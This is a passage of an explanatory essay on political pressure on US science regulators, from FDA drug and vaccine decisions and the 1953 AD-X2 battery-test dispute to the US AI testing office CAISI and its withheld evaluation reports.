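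A separate law requires vaccines to be "safe, pure, and potent". The FDA reads "potent" as requiring proof that they work.

| Protection | How it works | What a political appointee can do |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial evidence | Congress wrote the standard into law | Judge whether the evidence meets it, but not change it |
| Career reviewers | They sign scientific reviews, which managers may not alter once final | Overrule the conclusion, or push out senior scientists |
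| Advisory committees | Outside experts question the company and the agency in public, and vote | Ignore the vote, skip the meeting or replace members |
| Published reviews | The FDA posts its reviews of new drugs it approves, including internal disagreements | Little after an approval, but the law doesn't require the same openness about rejections |
| Courts | Judges can strike down arbitrary or unlawful decisions | Appeal, and meanwhile often carry on |

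### Laetrile and the pressure to approve

Laetrile is chemically related to a compound in apricot stones and can release cyanide in the body. Promoters sold it as a cancer treatment but also called it a vitamin, which would have exempted it from drug law. In 1972, police in California arrested a doctor who prescribed it, and his supporters then founded the Committee for Freedom of Choice in Cancer Therapy. Several of its leaders belonged to the John Birch Society, a far-right group, but the idea that government shouldn't stand between dying people and their doctors appealed to many others. Alaska legalised laetrile in 1976, and more than twenty states followed.

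These state laws could not lift the federal ban on shipping an unapproved drug across state lines. Patients sued, and an appeals court agreed with them that "safe" and "effective" had no meaning for the terminally ill. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *United States v. Rutherford* (1979), reasoning that Congress had made no exception for these patients and that a useless drug can hurt them if they take it instead of one that works.

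The National Cancer Institute, a government research agency, then responded to the demand for a test by asking doctors across the country for their successful laetrile cases. Although an estimated 70,000 Americans had tried the drug, the institute received only 93 cases, and a panel found that tumours had shrunk in six of them. Despite this weak evidence, the institute paid for a trial.

Charles Moertel of the Mayo Clinic and colleagues published the results in 1982 in *A Clinical Trial of Amygdalin (Laetrile) in the Treatment of Human Cancer*. They gave 178 patients the drug along with the diet, enzymes and vitamins that laetrile doctors recommended. Most patients were in good general condition, and a third had never had chemotherapy, so promoters could not fairly say that the researchers had picked hopeless cases. They found no substantial benefit. One patient's tumour shrank enough to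 count as a response but later grew again. Several patients showed signs of cyanide poisoning or had dangerous levels of cyanide in their blood.

The trial had no control group, so it could not have detected a small gain in survival. But the tumours involved rarely shrink by themselves, and a drug as good as its promoters claimed would have shrunk many of them.

Demand for laetrile fell in the following years, although clinics in Mexico kept selling it. The trial was probably only part of the reason, since laetrile's most famous patient, the actor Steve McQueen, had died in 1980. But believers in 1982 had to explain away a test of the treatment they themselves used, and some promoters did so by saying the researchers had used the wrong material.

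### Emergency contraception and the pressure to refuse

In 2003 the maker of Plan B, a pill that prevents pregnancy after sex, asked the FDA to let women buy it without a prescription. Two advisory committees voted 23 to 4 in favour, and the agency's reviewers agreed. In May 2004 a senior FDA official, Steven Galson, refused, saying there was too little evidence about girls under 16.

The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found in 2005 that the officials who would normally have signed the FDA's decision to refuse over-the-counter sales of Plan B disagreed with it and did not sign. From 1994 to 2004 the FDA decided 67 applications to switch a prescription drug to over-the-counter sale, and Plan B's was the only one it refused after its advisers had recommended approval. The FDA also demanded separate evidence about younger teenagers, which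 it had not required for other drugs.

That happened under George W. Bush, a Republican, but the administration of his Democratic successor, Barack Obama, did something similar. In December 2011 the FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, was ready to remove the remaining age limit. Obama's health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled her, the first time a health secretary had publicly overruled the FDA. Sebelius argued that some girls can become pregnant at 11 and that the studies had not shown whether girls so young could use the pill properly. Obama, who was less than a year from an election, supported her and mentioned his own daughters.

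Judge Edward Korman, a Reagan appointee, ruled against the administration in April 2013. He called Sebelius's decision "politically motivated, scientifically unjustified, and contrary to agency precedent", and pointed out that pharmacies sold more dangerous drugs to children of any age. Korman could compare the official explanation with the reviewers' signed opinions and the committees' vote. That June the FDA approved a one-pill version for everyone. But the maker had applied ten years before that, so the politicians who wanted to delay the pill had largely succeeded.

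### 2020: hydroxychloroquine

In 2004 Congress created a lower standard that the FDA can use to authorise products in an emergency. Officials need only find it reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective" and that its likely benefits outweigh its risks. This gives a political appointee much more discretion than the "substantial evidence" standard for ordinary approval.

Donald Trump began promoting hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, as a treatment for Covid in March 2020. He relied partly on a small, non-randomised French study. Its researchers gave the drug to 26 people but left six out of the analysis, including three who went into intensive care and one who died. On 28 March the FDA authorised the drug for hospital patients who could not join a trial. Rick Bright, the official who had formally requested the authorisation, later said that his superiors had pushed for much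 wider access and that he had proposed the hospital limit as a compromise.

In June RECOVERY, a large British trial, reported that hydroxychloroquine did not help. In its final results, 27% of the 1,561 patients assigned to the drug died within 28 days, compared with 25% of the 3,155 who received usual care, a difference that chance could explain. The FDA withdrew the authorisation on 15 June, 79 days after granting it. Peter Navarro, a White House adviser, blamed "deep state" officials, but the RECOVERY researchers had no stake in an American election.

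### 2020: the two-month rule

By summer the question was whether a vaccine would arrive before the election on 3 November. In August Trump accused the "deep state" at the FDA of trying to delay the answer until after the election. Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate for vice-president, said in September that she would not take Trump's word alone that a vaccine was safe. Both spoke before anyone had seen any results.

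On 8 September nine companies, including Pfizer, Moderna and Johnson & Johnson, pledged to seek approval or authorisation only after a large trial designed to meet regulators' requirements had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. They had a commercial reason to defend this standard, because a company that sold a distrusted vaccine could lose customers for its other vaccines too.

The FDA wanted companies to follow at least half of their trial participants for at least two months after the last dose before it authorised a vaccine. It reasoned that most serious reactions to vaccines appear within about six weeks. The White House held up the guidance for around two weeks, and Trump said it sounded like "a political move". On 6 October the FDA published the requirement in a document for its outside advisers. The White House cleared the guidance the same day, and Trump called it "another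 political hit job".

Trump was right about the rule's effect. Pfizer had started its main trial on 27 July and gave the two doses three weeks apart, so half of its volunteers did not reach the two-month mark until mid-November. He also had some grounds for his suspicion about the efficacy results. Pfizer had planned a first look at the data after 32 volunteers caught Covid, but it dropped that step after discussions with the FDA and left samples untested until just after the election. Under the original plan, voters might have heard good results in October, though the FDA would still have waited for the safety data. Waiting also did harm, since Covid was killing about a thousand Americans a day by early November.

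In the rule's defence, the agency had a medical reason for it and published it before anyone knew which vaccines worked. Pfizer's vaccine then passed easily. Of the 170 volunteers who fell ill in the main analysis, 162 had received the placebo and eight the vaccine. The two groups were about the same size, so the vaccine had prevented roughly 1 − 8/162, or 95%, of cases. The advisers voted 17 to 4 in favour on 10 December. The next day, according to several newspapers, the White House chief of staff told Stephen Hahn, the FDA's commissioner, to authorise the vaccine that day or resign. Hahn disputed that account. He authorised the vaccine that evening, probably hours earlier than he otherwise would have.

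The Pew Research Center repeatedly asked Americans whether they would definitely or probably get a Covid vaccine.

| Pew survey | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | 79% | 65% | 14 points |
| September 2020 | 58% | 44% | 14 points |
| November 2020 | 69% | 50% | 19 points |
| February 2021 (including those already vaccinated) | 83% | 56% | 27 points |

Willingness to get a Covid vaccine fell by 21 points in both parties while Trump and the FDA were arguing about speed. It then recovered by 25 points among Democrats but only 12 among Republicans. The trial results came out in November and Joe Biden took office in January, so we can't tell from the polls how much of the recovery was due to the evidence and how much to the change of president. A survey experiment by Scott Bokemper, Gregory Huber and colleagues isolated the effect of politics by varying when the FDA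 approved an imaginary vaccine. People had less confidence in the vaccine if it was approved a week before the election than if it was approved a week after.

Biden's White House also acted before the FDA had finished its review, announcing in August 2021 that booster shots would begin on 20 September. Two of the FDA's top vaccine scientists soon announced they were leaving, and they co-wrote an article arguing that most people did not yet need boosters. The agency's advisers voted 16 to 2 against offering boosters to everyone over 15, but then backed them for older and high-risk people. The FDA largely followed that advice, although it opened boosters to all adults in November.

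### Placebo trials for new vaccines

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines who became Trump's health secretary in 2025, has mostly asked for more testing. MPR News' *RFK Jr. to require placebo-controlled studies for new vaccines* (2025) reported that his department planned to make companies test every new vaccine against an inert placebo before approval. A spokesman, Andrew Nixon, called this a "radical departure from past practices". He claimed that the Covid vaccine was the only one on the recommended childhood schedule that had been tested that way.

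It is reasonable to want an inert placebo, because a trial that compares a new vaccine with an older one will miss any side effect they share. But Nixon was wrong about the history. Most vaccines on the schedule went through a placebo trial at some point, according to *RFK Jr. wants all new vaccines tested against a placebo* (Rogin, 2025). One exception was Prevnar, which protects against pneumococcal disease. Its researchers gave a meningitis vaccine to more than 15,000 children in the control group because they didn't want to give them four injections that could do them no good.

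The same concern applies whenever a good vaccine already exists. Testing an improved measles vaccine against a placebo would leave some children unprotected. A World Health Organization panel said in 2013 that it was unclear when, if ever, such a trial could be justified. Mark Hyman, a doctor and wellness influencer, suggested using people who refuse vaccines anyway, such as the Amish, as the control group. But as the biostatistician Natalie Dean told Rogin, that group would not be randomly assigned, so the study would lose what makes a placebo trial valuable.

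Critics think the requirement is meant to cause delay. Paul Offit, a vaccine expert at the University of Pennsylvania, told NPR that Kennedy wants vaccines to be "more expensive, less available and more feared". BioSpace's *Is the New HHS Vaccine Requirement Anti-Vaccine Activism Disguised as Policy?* reported that Offit thinks it is. Science-Based Medicine's *HHS is weaponizing evidence based medicine to falsely portray vaccines as unsafe* makes the same charge. Peter Hotez of Baylor College of Medicine called the requirement "a recipe for paralysis", particularly for Covid vaccines. Manufacturers update those vaccines as the virus changes, so the strain would be out of date by the end of a trial.

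A rough calculation supports Hotez. Suppose one unvaccinated person in 1,000 would go to hospital with Covid in a season, and an updated vaccine halves that risk. To have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit, a trial would need about 47,000 people in each group:

7.84 × (0.001 + 0.0005) / (0.001 − 0.0005)² ≈ 47,000

A trial that counted milder infections could be much smaller, but it would not answer the question that matters most to a healthy adult.

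In response, Kennedy told senators that he was not proposing to retest all childhood vaccines. His department also argued that checks after approval are too weak to rely on, because the national reporting system captures fewer than 1% of vaccine injuries (WRTV's *HHS to mandate placebo testing on ‘all new vaccines’*). People do fail to report many side effects, especially mild ones, but a placebo trial is a poor way to find rare ones. In April 2021, the reporting system helped officials spot six cases of an unusual blood clot among 6.8 million people who had received Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. At that rate, a trial that vaccinated 20,000 people would have had about a 2% chance of including even one case.

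The best version of the demand applied only to healthy younger adults. In May 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and its vaccine chief, Vinay Prasad, proposed placebo trials of updated Covid vaccines for this group. They would still approve the vaccines for older and high-risk people on the basis of antibody tests. Most healthy younger adults had already had Covid or a vaccine, and nobody knew how much another dose would help them, which made a placebo much easier to defend.

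Even so, the new requirement restricted access from the first day. That August the FDA limited the updated vaccines to people over 64 and younger people with a medical condition that put them at risk. The approval no longer covered a healthy 40-year-old, although no new trial had found harm.

In February 2026 the agency went further and refused to review Moderna's new flu vaccine for older adults, because the company had compared it with a standard flu shot instead of the stronger one recommended for people over 64. Moderna said that FDA staff had earlier accepted that comparison. The FDA reversed its decision about a week later, after Moderna offered to do another study in older people. Prasad's scientific objection to the comparison was reasonable, but he raised it after the company had finished a trial of about 40,000 people.

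### The dismissed advisers

The FDA decides whether companies may sell a vaccine. A separate committee, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), recommends who should get it, and insurers generally have to cover what it recommends. In June 2025 Kennedy dismissed all 17 of the committee's members. He said that conflicts of interest had made it a rubber stamp and that only replacing every member would restore trust.

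Genevieve Kanter and colleagues found that the share of ACIP members who reported a conflict of interest fell from 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. Conflicts are a good reason to examine a panel, but members with one could abstain, which would have been a much smaller remedy than dismissing everyone.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued, partly under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions (Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026)). On 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy ruled largely in their favour. He found that Kennedy had ignored a law requiring balanced advisory panels and had picked "distinctly unqualified" people (Raymond's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026)). Murphy blocked 13 of the new members and set aside the votes the panel had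 taken under Kennedy. He also stopped a cut in the number of routine childhood vaccines.

The government appealed only the order on the 13 members. Its lawyer told the appeals court in October that the panel could no longer meet to make recommendations on flu shots and other vaccines. Appeal judge David Barron complained that Murphy had not explained why the law allowed him to block the appointees. By then the panel had not met since the ruling and had cancelled two meetings. Murphy had stopped Kennedy's panel from changing vaccine policy but could not bring back the committee Kennedy had dismissed.

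### Mifepristone

The FDA approved mifepristone, the main American abortion pill, in 2000. It later dropped a rule requiring patients to collect the pill in person, so women in states that ban abortion can receive it by post. Opponents of abortion want the FDA to restore the rule.

Opponents of the abortion pill gained a scientific argument in April 2025, when the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank, published an analysis of insurance claims. It reported that 10.9% of women had a serious complication within 45 days of taking the pill, while the FDA's label gives a figure below 0.5%. Kennedy called the findings alarming and told the FDA to review the drug. Critics replied that the think tank had not named its database or put the work through peer review, and that it had counted many emergency visits that may not have involved a serious injury. *FDA just launched a study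 on the abortion pill* (Mogensen, 2026) reports that health experts also warned that the FDA's review could skip over established science.

A surprising finding in a large set of insurance claims is a fair reason to look again, because a regulator who never did would miss real harms, but how the FDA looks matters more. Perrone (2026), in *FDA says its safety review of abortion pill will continue*, reports that the agency is using a "statistical data mining method" on health records and insurance data to discover "unknown safety concerns". If analysts check a harmless drug for 200 harms at a 5% false-alarm rate, they should expect about ten false alarms, though good data-mining methods correct for this. Readers can judge the result only if the FDA says how many harms it looked for and which women it compared.

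The agency told a court in October that it would finish the study by mid-December 2026, report by March 2027 and then decide whether to restrict the drug. Whatever the reason for it, this timetable let the administration postpone the decision until after the midterms. Abortion opponents condemned the timetable. Some on the right see the review as an excuse to avoid restricting the drug, while critics on the left see it as a route to restriction.

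Courts have not reliably defended the FDA's judgement on the abortion drug mifepristone. In 2023 a federal judge in Texas suspended the drug's approval, 23 years after the agency had granted it. The Supreme Court put his order on hold and in 2024 unanimously threw out the case, because the doctors who had sued had suffered no injury from the FDA's decisions. The Court did not decide the scientific dispute, and Louisiana has since brought a similar case. The Supreme Court has blocked any change to the drug's availability until that case returns to it.

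### An agency without a permanent head

Makary resigned on 12 May 2026. He later said that tobacco companies had used their connections in the administration to press him to approve fruit-flavoured vapes, and that he had refused. Makary is defending his own record, but Inquisitr's *Sara Brenner to replace Kyle Diamantas as acting FDA commissioner* (2026) reports that CBS News' sources also described White House pressure over vapes. If they are right, the administration wanted stricter tests for vaccines but easier approval of flavoured vapes, and a general concern for safety can't easily explain both.

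Trump's next FDA nominee, Heidi Overton, called vaccines and mifepristone safe and effective at her Senate hearing in September, but declined to say that Trump can be wrong (Russo, 2026, *Trump's FDA pick Heidi Overton calls vaccines, mifepristone safe and effective*). The White House withdrew her nomination in November after her views on vaccines, abortion pills and vapes cost her support in the Senate (Gardner, 2026, *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton*). According to Inquisitr, anti-abortion senators had sought "final assurances". It isn't clear what they wanted her to promise, but a nominee who promised to restrict mifepristone would have decided the outcome before the FDA finished its study.

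On 30 November Kennedy chose Sara Brenner as acting FDA commissioner. *MAHA ally Sara Brenner becomes acting FDA chief* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes her as a vaccine sceptic and an ally of Kennedy's "Make America Healthy Again" movement. In April 2025 she had told FDA officials to delay a decision on Novavax's Covid vaccine, which the agency approved the following month with new restrictions. Acting heads can typically serve only 210 days, and Democrats take control of the Senate in January, so a series of temporary commissioners may run the FDA until Trump leaves office. Bill Cassidy, the Republican who chairs the Senate health committee, has warned that temporary commissioners would be easier for Kennedy to influence.

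Other critics think political favour now helps some products. Newsday's commentary *FDA turmoil* (2026) argues that the administration has tied certain drug approvals to political considerations. Democrats and outside lawyers have questioned a voucher programme that Brenner helped to oversee, which speeds up decisions on drugs the administration favours. On 7 December, Gorski's *Quelle surprise! Trump and RFK Jr. are overruling FDA scientists* (2026) drew on a New York Times report to argue that Kennedy is weakening the FDA in every area except vaccines.

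### Which protections held

The 1962 standard has worked best against pressure to approve ineffective drugs. More than twenty state legislatures backed laetrile, but the FDA never approved it. Hydroxychloroquine was authorised because emergency law requires only that a drug "may" work, but a good trial led the FDA to revoke the authorisation within weeks.

The standard has been much weaker against pressure to delay or restrict something useful. An official who approves a drug without controlled trials plainly breaks the law, but one who asks for another study can nearly always give a scientific reason, and the law sets no clear limit on how many studies officials can request. Galson and Sebelius used that freedom against Plan B, and Kennedy's department has used it against vaccines.

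Scientists and advisers have mostly been able to protect the written record from political pressure, but not the final decision. Politicians could overrule the reviewers of Plan B but couldn't make them agree, and the reviewers' written disagreement helped to win the case years later. This protection depends on independent people holding those jobs, since a secretary who can replace the people who would object has less need to overrule them. Peter Marks, Prasad's predecessor as vaccine chief, left under pressure in March 2025 and wrote that Kennedy wanted "subservient confirmation of his misinformation and lies".

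Judges appointed by presidents of both parties have ruled against political interference, but they act late and only when someone with a recognised injury sues. The two-month rule held without court action. The FDA had published it before the results came in, and the companies had already promised to meet the regulator's standard, so the White House had no company willing to apply for a shortcut.

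### What AI testing lacks

Dario Amodei of Anthropic compares frontier models to drugs, but an AI regulator would start without most of these protections. Congress has not defined what evidence would show that a model is safe enough to release, and the science may not yet support a definition. Moertel's team could check whether tumours shrank, but AI evaluators have no outcome as clear for most of the dangers Amodei lists.

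Drugs also stay the same after approval, while AI developers keep changing their models. Drug companies pay fees that fund the FDA's reviews, but they cannot choose their reviewer or refuse to hand over trial data. AI developers can still choose most of their outside evaluators and refuse to give them data.

The federal scheme for frontier models uses a classified benchmark and a private framework, so it leaves no public record like the one that helped Korman. The order that established the scheme also does not name an outside committee to question the decision.

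## Can a government laboratory report unwelcome results? A 1953 battery test and the US AI testing office

In 1947 Jess Ritchie, a businessman in Oakland, California, began selling a powder, later known as AD-X2, that he said could revive dead car batteries. The National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, concluded that the powder did nothing. In 1953 the Secretary of Commerce forced out the Bureau's director, Allen Astin, who had stood by that result.

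The Bureau is now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI and is still part of the Commerce Department. *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, NIST's own history of the affair, is naturally sympathetic to the scientists, but it also records mistakes that helped Ritchie make his case.

### The battery tests

The Bureau had tested battery additives since 1919 and had never found one that helped. AD-X2 was mostly sodium sulfate and magnesium sulfate (the main ingredient of Epsom salts), which chemists had considered useless in batteries since 1902. George Vinal, who ran the Bureau's battery work, therefore saw no point in testing it. Bureau policy was also not to test a commercial product unless another government agency asked, and not to name one in a publication.

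In January 1949 Vinal tested the powder on two batteries anyway. The results gave him no reason to change his mind, and he told nobody outside the Bureau about them. Ritchie kept complaining that the government had condemned his product without testing it, and to outsiders the complaint appeared to be true.

The Federal Trade Commission and the Post Office, which were investigating Ritchie's advertising, later asked for formal tests. The main difficulty was explaining why AD-X2 had so many satisfied customers. A neglected battery often recovers if its owner charges it slowly, and Ritchie instructed customers to do that. The Bureau therefore charged treated and untreated battery cells in the same way, and found that the treated cells did no better.

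By 1951 Ritchie was asking his distributors to write to Congress, and 28 senators and one congressman contacted the Bureau on his behalf. Astin, then the acting director, decided in 1952 to settle the matter with a test based on a procedure that Ritchie had supplied. It worked as follows:

1. Astin wrote to Ritchie beforehand that he would expect him to accept a negative result, and that the Bureau would change its position after a positive one.
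2. Astin had AD-X2 put into half of the batteries, chosen at random, and kept the only record of which ones they were.
3. Bureau scientists who did not know which batteries contained the powder ran the tests, and Ritchie could send an observer.
4. A panel that included Ritchie's own people examined the plates from ten batteries, five treated and five untreated. They could not tell the two groups apart.

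The panel's inspection was a fair test of AD-X2. Someone guessing would have only a 1 in 252 chance of sorting ten batteries correctly into two groups of five, so a correct answer would have been strong evidence for the powder.

But Astin had left one detail out of the written agreement. Ritchie's procedure called for replacing some acid with water whenever the liquid in a battery became too dense. AD-X2 makes the liquid slightly denser, so the treated batteries might have received fresh water when the untreated ones did not. Astin thought they had compromised on a higher density limit and on handling both groups the same way. After the Bureau reported in July that the powder had no benefit, Ritchie denied agreeing to the compromise, called it "a ruinous deviation" and complained of nine other changes.

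The Bureau had already written to a senator in 1951 that additive sellers' "recommended methods of test change as each previous one is refuted". Still, a signed document would have made Ritchie's main objection much harder to defend.

The staff of the Senate Small Business Committee sided with Ritchie and asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to run its own tests. In December 1952 the committee published a statement by Keith Laidler saying that the results gave "complete support" to Ritchie's claims. Laidler, a chemist, had been Ritchie's consultant and was now the committee's. The committee left out a comment by one of the MIT scientists that he could not connect the effects he saw with any benefit in normal use.

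MIT had worked with very dilute acid, like the acid in a nearly flat battery. When the Bureau repeated the experiments, it could confirm only one of eight findings, that treated cells gave off smaller bubbles. But by then newspapers had reported that two of the country's best laboratories disagreed about a simple product.

### How Astin lost his job

Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953 after campaigning on a promise to support small business. His Commerce Secretary, Sinclair Weeks, received stacks of letters from Ritchie's distributors. Weeks was also a director of a company that had spent $1,300 on a new battery, and the AD-X2 people then got the old one working again.

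Weeks asked an assistant secretary, Craig Sheaffer, to investigate. On 4 March Sheaffer ordered the Bureau to stop giving the public any information about battery additives. A Commerce official told the Bureau to burn its printed circular on the additives, but agreed to have the copies locked away instead. The head of the Bureau's photographic laboratory copied the underlying data to make sure it survived. The Bureau's next account of its tests, the National Bureau of Standards' *Report on Battery Additives* (1953), carried a notice that only the Commerce Department could release it. As far as NIST's historian could determine, nobody ever lifted the ban.

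Sheaffer asked for Astin's resignation on 24 March. A week later Weeks told the Senate committee that the Bureau's scientists had not been objective enough, "because they discount entirely the play of the market place". According to a 1953 account from the American Institute of Physics (AIP), Weeks also cited field tests by a private company in New Jersey. His associates reportedly told journalists that Astin would have had to leave even without the battery dispute, although Weeks's public statement was almost entirely about the dispute.

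Weeks had one good argument. A bad report from the Bureau could lead the Post Office to stop a company's mail and the Federal Trade Commission to stop its advertising. A small company that thought the Bureau had made a mistake could hardly fight the whole federal government. This is a strong reason to let outsiders check a government laboratory's work. Before his dismissal, Astin had urged Weeks in writing to have the National Academy of Sciences review the battery tests, but Weeks did not reply.

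### How he got it back

On the morning of 3 April, employees found two dozen carnations at the Bureau's gates with a card "in memory of" Astin and the Bureau's traditions, according to History Today's *AD-X2*. About 400 employees threatened to resign. The Federation of American Scientists and the American Physical Society protested, and newspapers that had portrayed Ritchie as the victim began to portray Astin as one.

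The staff had unusual bargaining power because the Bureau also developed guided missiles and the fuses that set off shells near their targets. The head of its weapons work warned that his people had high-salary offers from industry and that losing them would set back the whole missile programme. Detlev Bronk, president of the National Academy of Sciences, also had bargaining power because Weeks now wanted the Academy to review the battery tests. Bronk refused unless Astin stayed on in the meantime. Weeks agreed on 17 April, a day before Astin's resignation was to take effect.

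The Senate committee held five days of hearings in June. Its chairman, Edward Thye, asked how a hard-headed businessman could keep ordering AD-X2 for his fleet if it didn't work. Astin replied that the man would have real data if he treated half of his batteries, used them all the same way and checked them every month. He does not seem to have convinced many senators. But Harold Weber, who had led the MIT tests, told them that his work could not settle whether AD-X2 was commercially useful. After that the committee could no longer cite MIT against the Bureau, and it recommended no legislation.

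Weeks reinstated Astin permanently in August, on the unanimous advice of the Bureau's Visiting Committee, a panel of distinguished scientists that reviewed the Bureau every year. The Academy settled the scientific question only on 30 October, when it reported that the Bureau's battery testing was excellent and AD-X2 was "without merit". Astin therefore owed his job mainly to the protests and to two groups of scientists whose help Weeks needed.

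Ritchie did well too. The Post Office cancelled its fraud order against him, and in 1956 the Federal Trade Commission dropped its case after one of its hearing examiners decided that customers' testimonials offset the scientific evidence. According to APS News' *In AD-X2 Controversy, Allen Astin and APS Defend Federal Science* (2024), Weeks never officially accepted that the Bureau was right about the powder.

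The Bureau eventually gave up testing commercial products. It also lost its weapons divisions, with about 2,000 people, to the armed forces in September 1953. A second committee set up by Weeks had recommended the transfer because weapons work was crowding out the Bureau's basic research. The transfer probably helped the research, but it also meant that a future director who angered a Commerce Secretary would not have the missile programme's support.

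### From safety institute to CAISI

The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Joe Biden's direction, and the institute reached testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic the following year. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said at the time that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

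The office's work changed little when it was renamed CAISI. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including evaluations of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

Political appointees intervened more directly in the choice of its director. In April 2026 the job went to Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic. The Washington Post reported, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* repeated, that officials pushed him out after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds that the White House stepped in, partly out of hostility to Anthropic, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. The Commerce Department instead told the conservative Daily Signal that it had chosen Burns but had "decided to move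 in a different direction" while he was still being hired (Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). It appointed Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term.

The accounts differ on whether Burns had started, but in both, the administration reversed its own choice within days. The department gave no reason. It is fair to worry about a former Anthropic employee overseeing tests of Anthropic's models, but Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI, was still CAISI's head of AI safety that July, so a past job with a developer did not rule someone out of a senior post there.

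On 5 May CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before and after release, in classified settings if necessary. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what a model would do for someone who bypassed its safeguards. This is better access than most outside evaluators have. Later that month, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed the details of these agreements from its website without explanation.

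### The halt to public reports

In June the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, as the Wall Street Journal first reported on 9 June. Gizmodo's retelling, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, described the halt as a pause while officials implemented Trump's new executive order on AI. Officials worried that criminals or terrorists could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The order also gave other agencies work that some people in the administration thought CAISI was already doing, so the halt may have resulted partly from a struggle over who would test AI. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was among the officials who gave the instruction, and the Journal described the order as a win for him.

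Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser. He asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", arguing that American researchers and companies build on the published findings (Budd, 2026). He also pointed out that CAISI had publicly compared Chinese models with American ones and warned about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

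This is a persuasive argument to make to a Republican administration because it presents publication as a way to compete with China, but it is a weaker defence of publishing unwelcome results. A government that published its tests of Chinese models and withheld its tests of American ones would meet Budd's main concern, but Americans would learn little from its reports about the models most of them use. Budd did, however, ask for CAISI's research in general and did not limit the request to China.

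The administration has a better case for secrecy than Sheaffer had. Nobody could do harm with the news that a battery powder was useless, whereas a detailed report on a model without safeguards might show an attacker what to try. But this argument applies mainly to the details. In the documents they publish with new releases, OpenAI and Anthropic have both listed vulnerabilities that UK AISI found in their models, so they evidently thought that much was safe to disclose.

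A complete halt at least treats every company alike. Selective publication would be worse, as a simple example shows. Suppose half of all tested models have a serious flaw, and officials release 90% of the clean reports but only 30% of the bad ones. Among the published reports, the share that describe a flaw would be

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9) = 25%

although the true share is 50%. And a model whose report never came out would have an 87.5% chance of being flawed:

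0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1) = 87.5%

Readers could correct for the missing reports if they knew how officials chose, but officials who were protecting a company would hardly tell them.

Companies can create the same bias by quoting results that the government keeps private. This happened to the Bureau in the 1940s with a waterproof paint called Aquella. The Bureau's first report rated the paint "excellent" on two walls and "good" on two more. After further exposure, the Bureau rated three of the walls "good" and one "poor". A New York City board published the first report in full, without the later results, and approved the paint. The Bureau's director sent out a letter correcting magazine articles about Aquella, but Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace, a Democrat, retracted it after the governor of Georgia complained.

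CAISI is in a similar position. During the June 2026 dispute over Anthropic's new models, the company announced that CAISI's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That may well be true, but CAISI had just lost the ability to publish a report that would let others check the claim.

Congress began asking about the missing reports in August. Fall had already resigned in July after about three months, and Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, had taken over as acting head (Troutman Mitchell, 2026, *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns*).

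### The request about British testing

In late September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from UK AISI. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quoted the explanation "because they're American companies". The White House also wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared them with partners, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

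*США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), in the Russian business daily Kommersant, cites Politico's report that the companies did not object, and says that Anthropic limited UK AISI's access to its new Claude Mythos 5.1. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

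It makes sense to want a head start. If a model is very good at finding software flaws, the first government to use it can repair its own systems before anyone else knows about the flaws. But a head start requires only a short delay for the British, and keeping them out until release would waste a useful second opinion. If two testers each catch 70% of serious flaws, and they miss different ones at random, together they catch 91%:

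1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91

In practice testers tend to miss some of the same things, so the gain would be smaller. The request would also have weakened one of the few ways the public still learned what any government had found in American models, since developers were including UK AISI's findings in their own documents.

The administration soon changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a report in the Telegraph on 11 October that American developers could again give the British early access. A testing arrangement between two allied governments had stopped and restarted within about three weeks because of some officials' preferences. No law seems to have required the original request or the reversal.

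### Closer to the White House

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that officials at CAISI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISI had by then been renamed CAISSI because Trump had ordered the government to say "super intelligence". The story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relied on two former officials who asked to remain anonymous. The White House did not answer specific questions about the office. Critics worried that officials might alter or tone down CAISSI's findings to please the technology industry.

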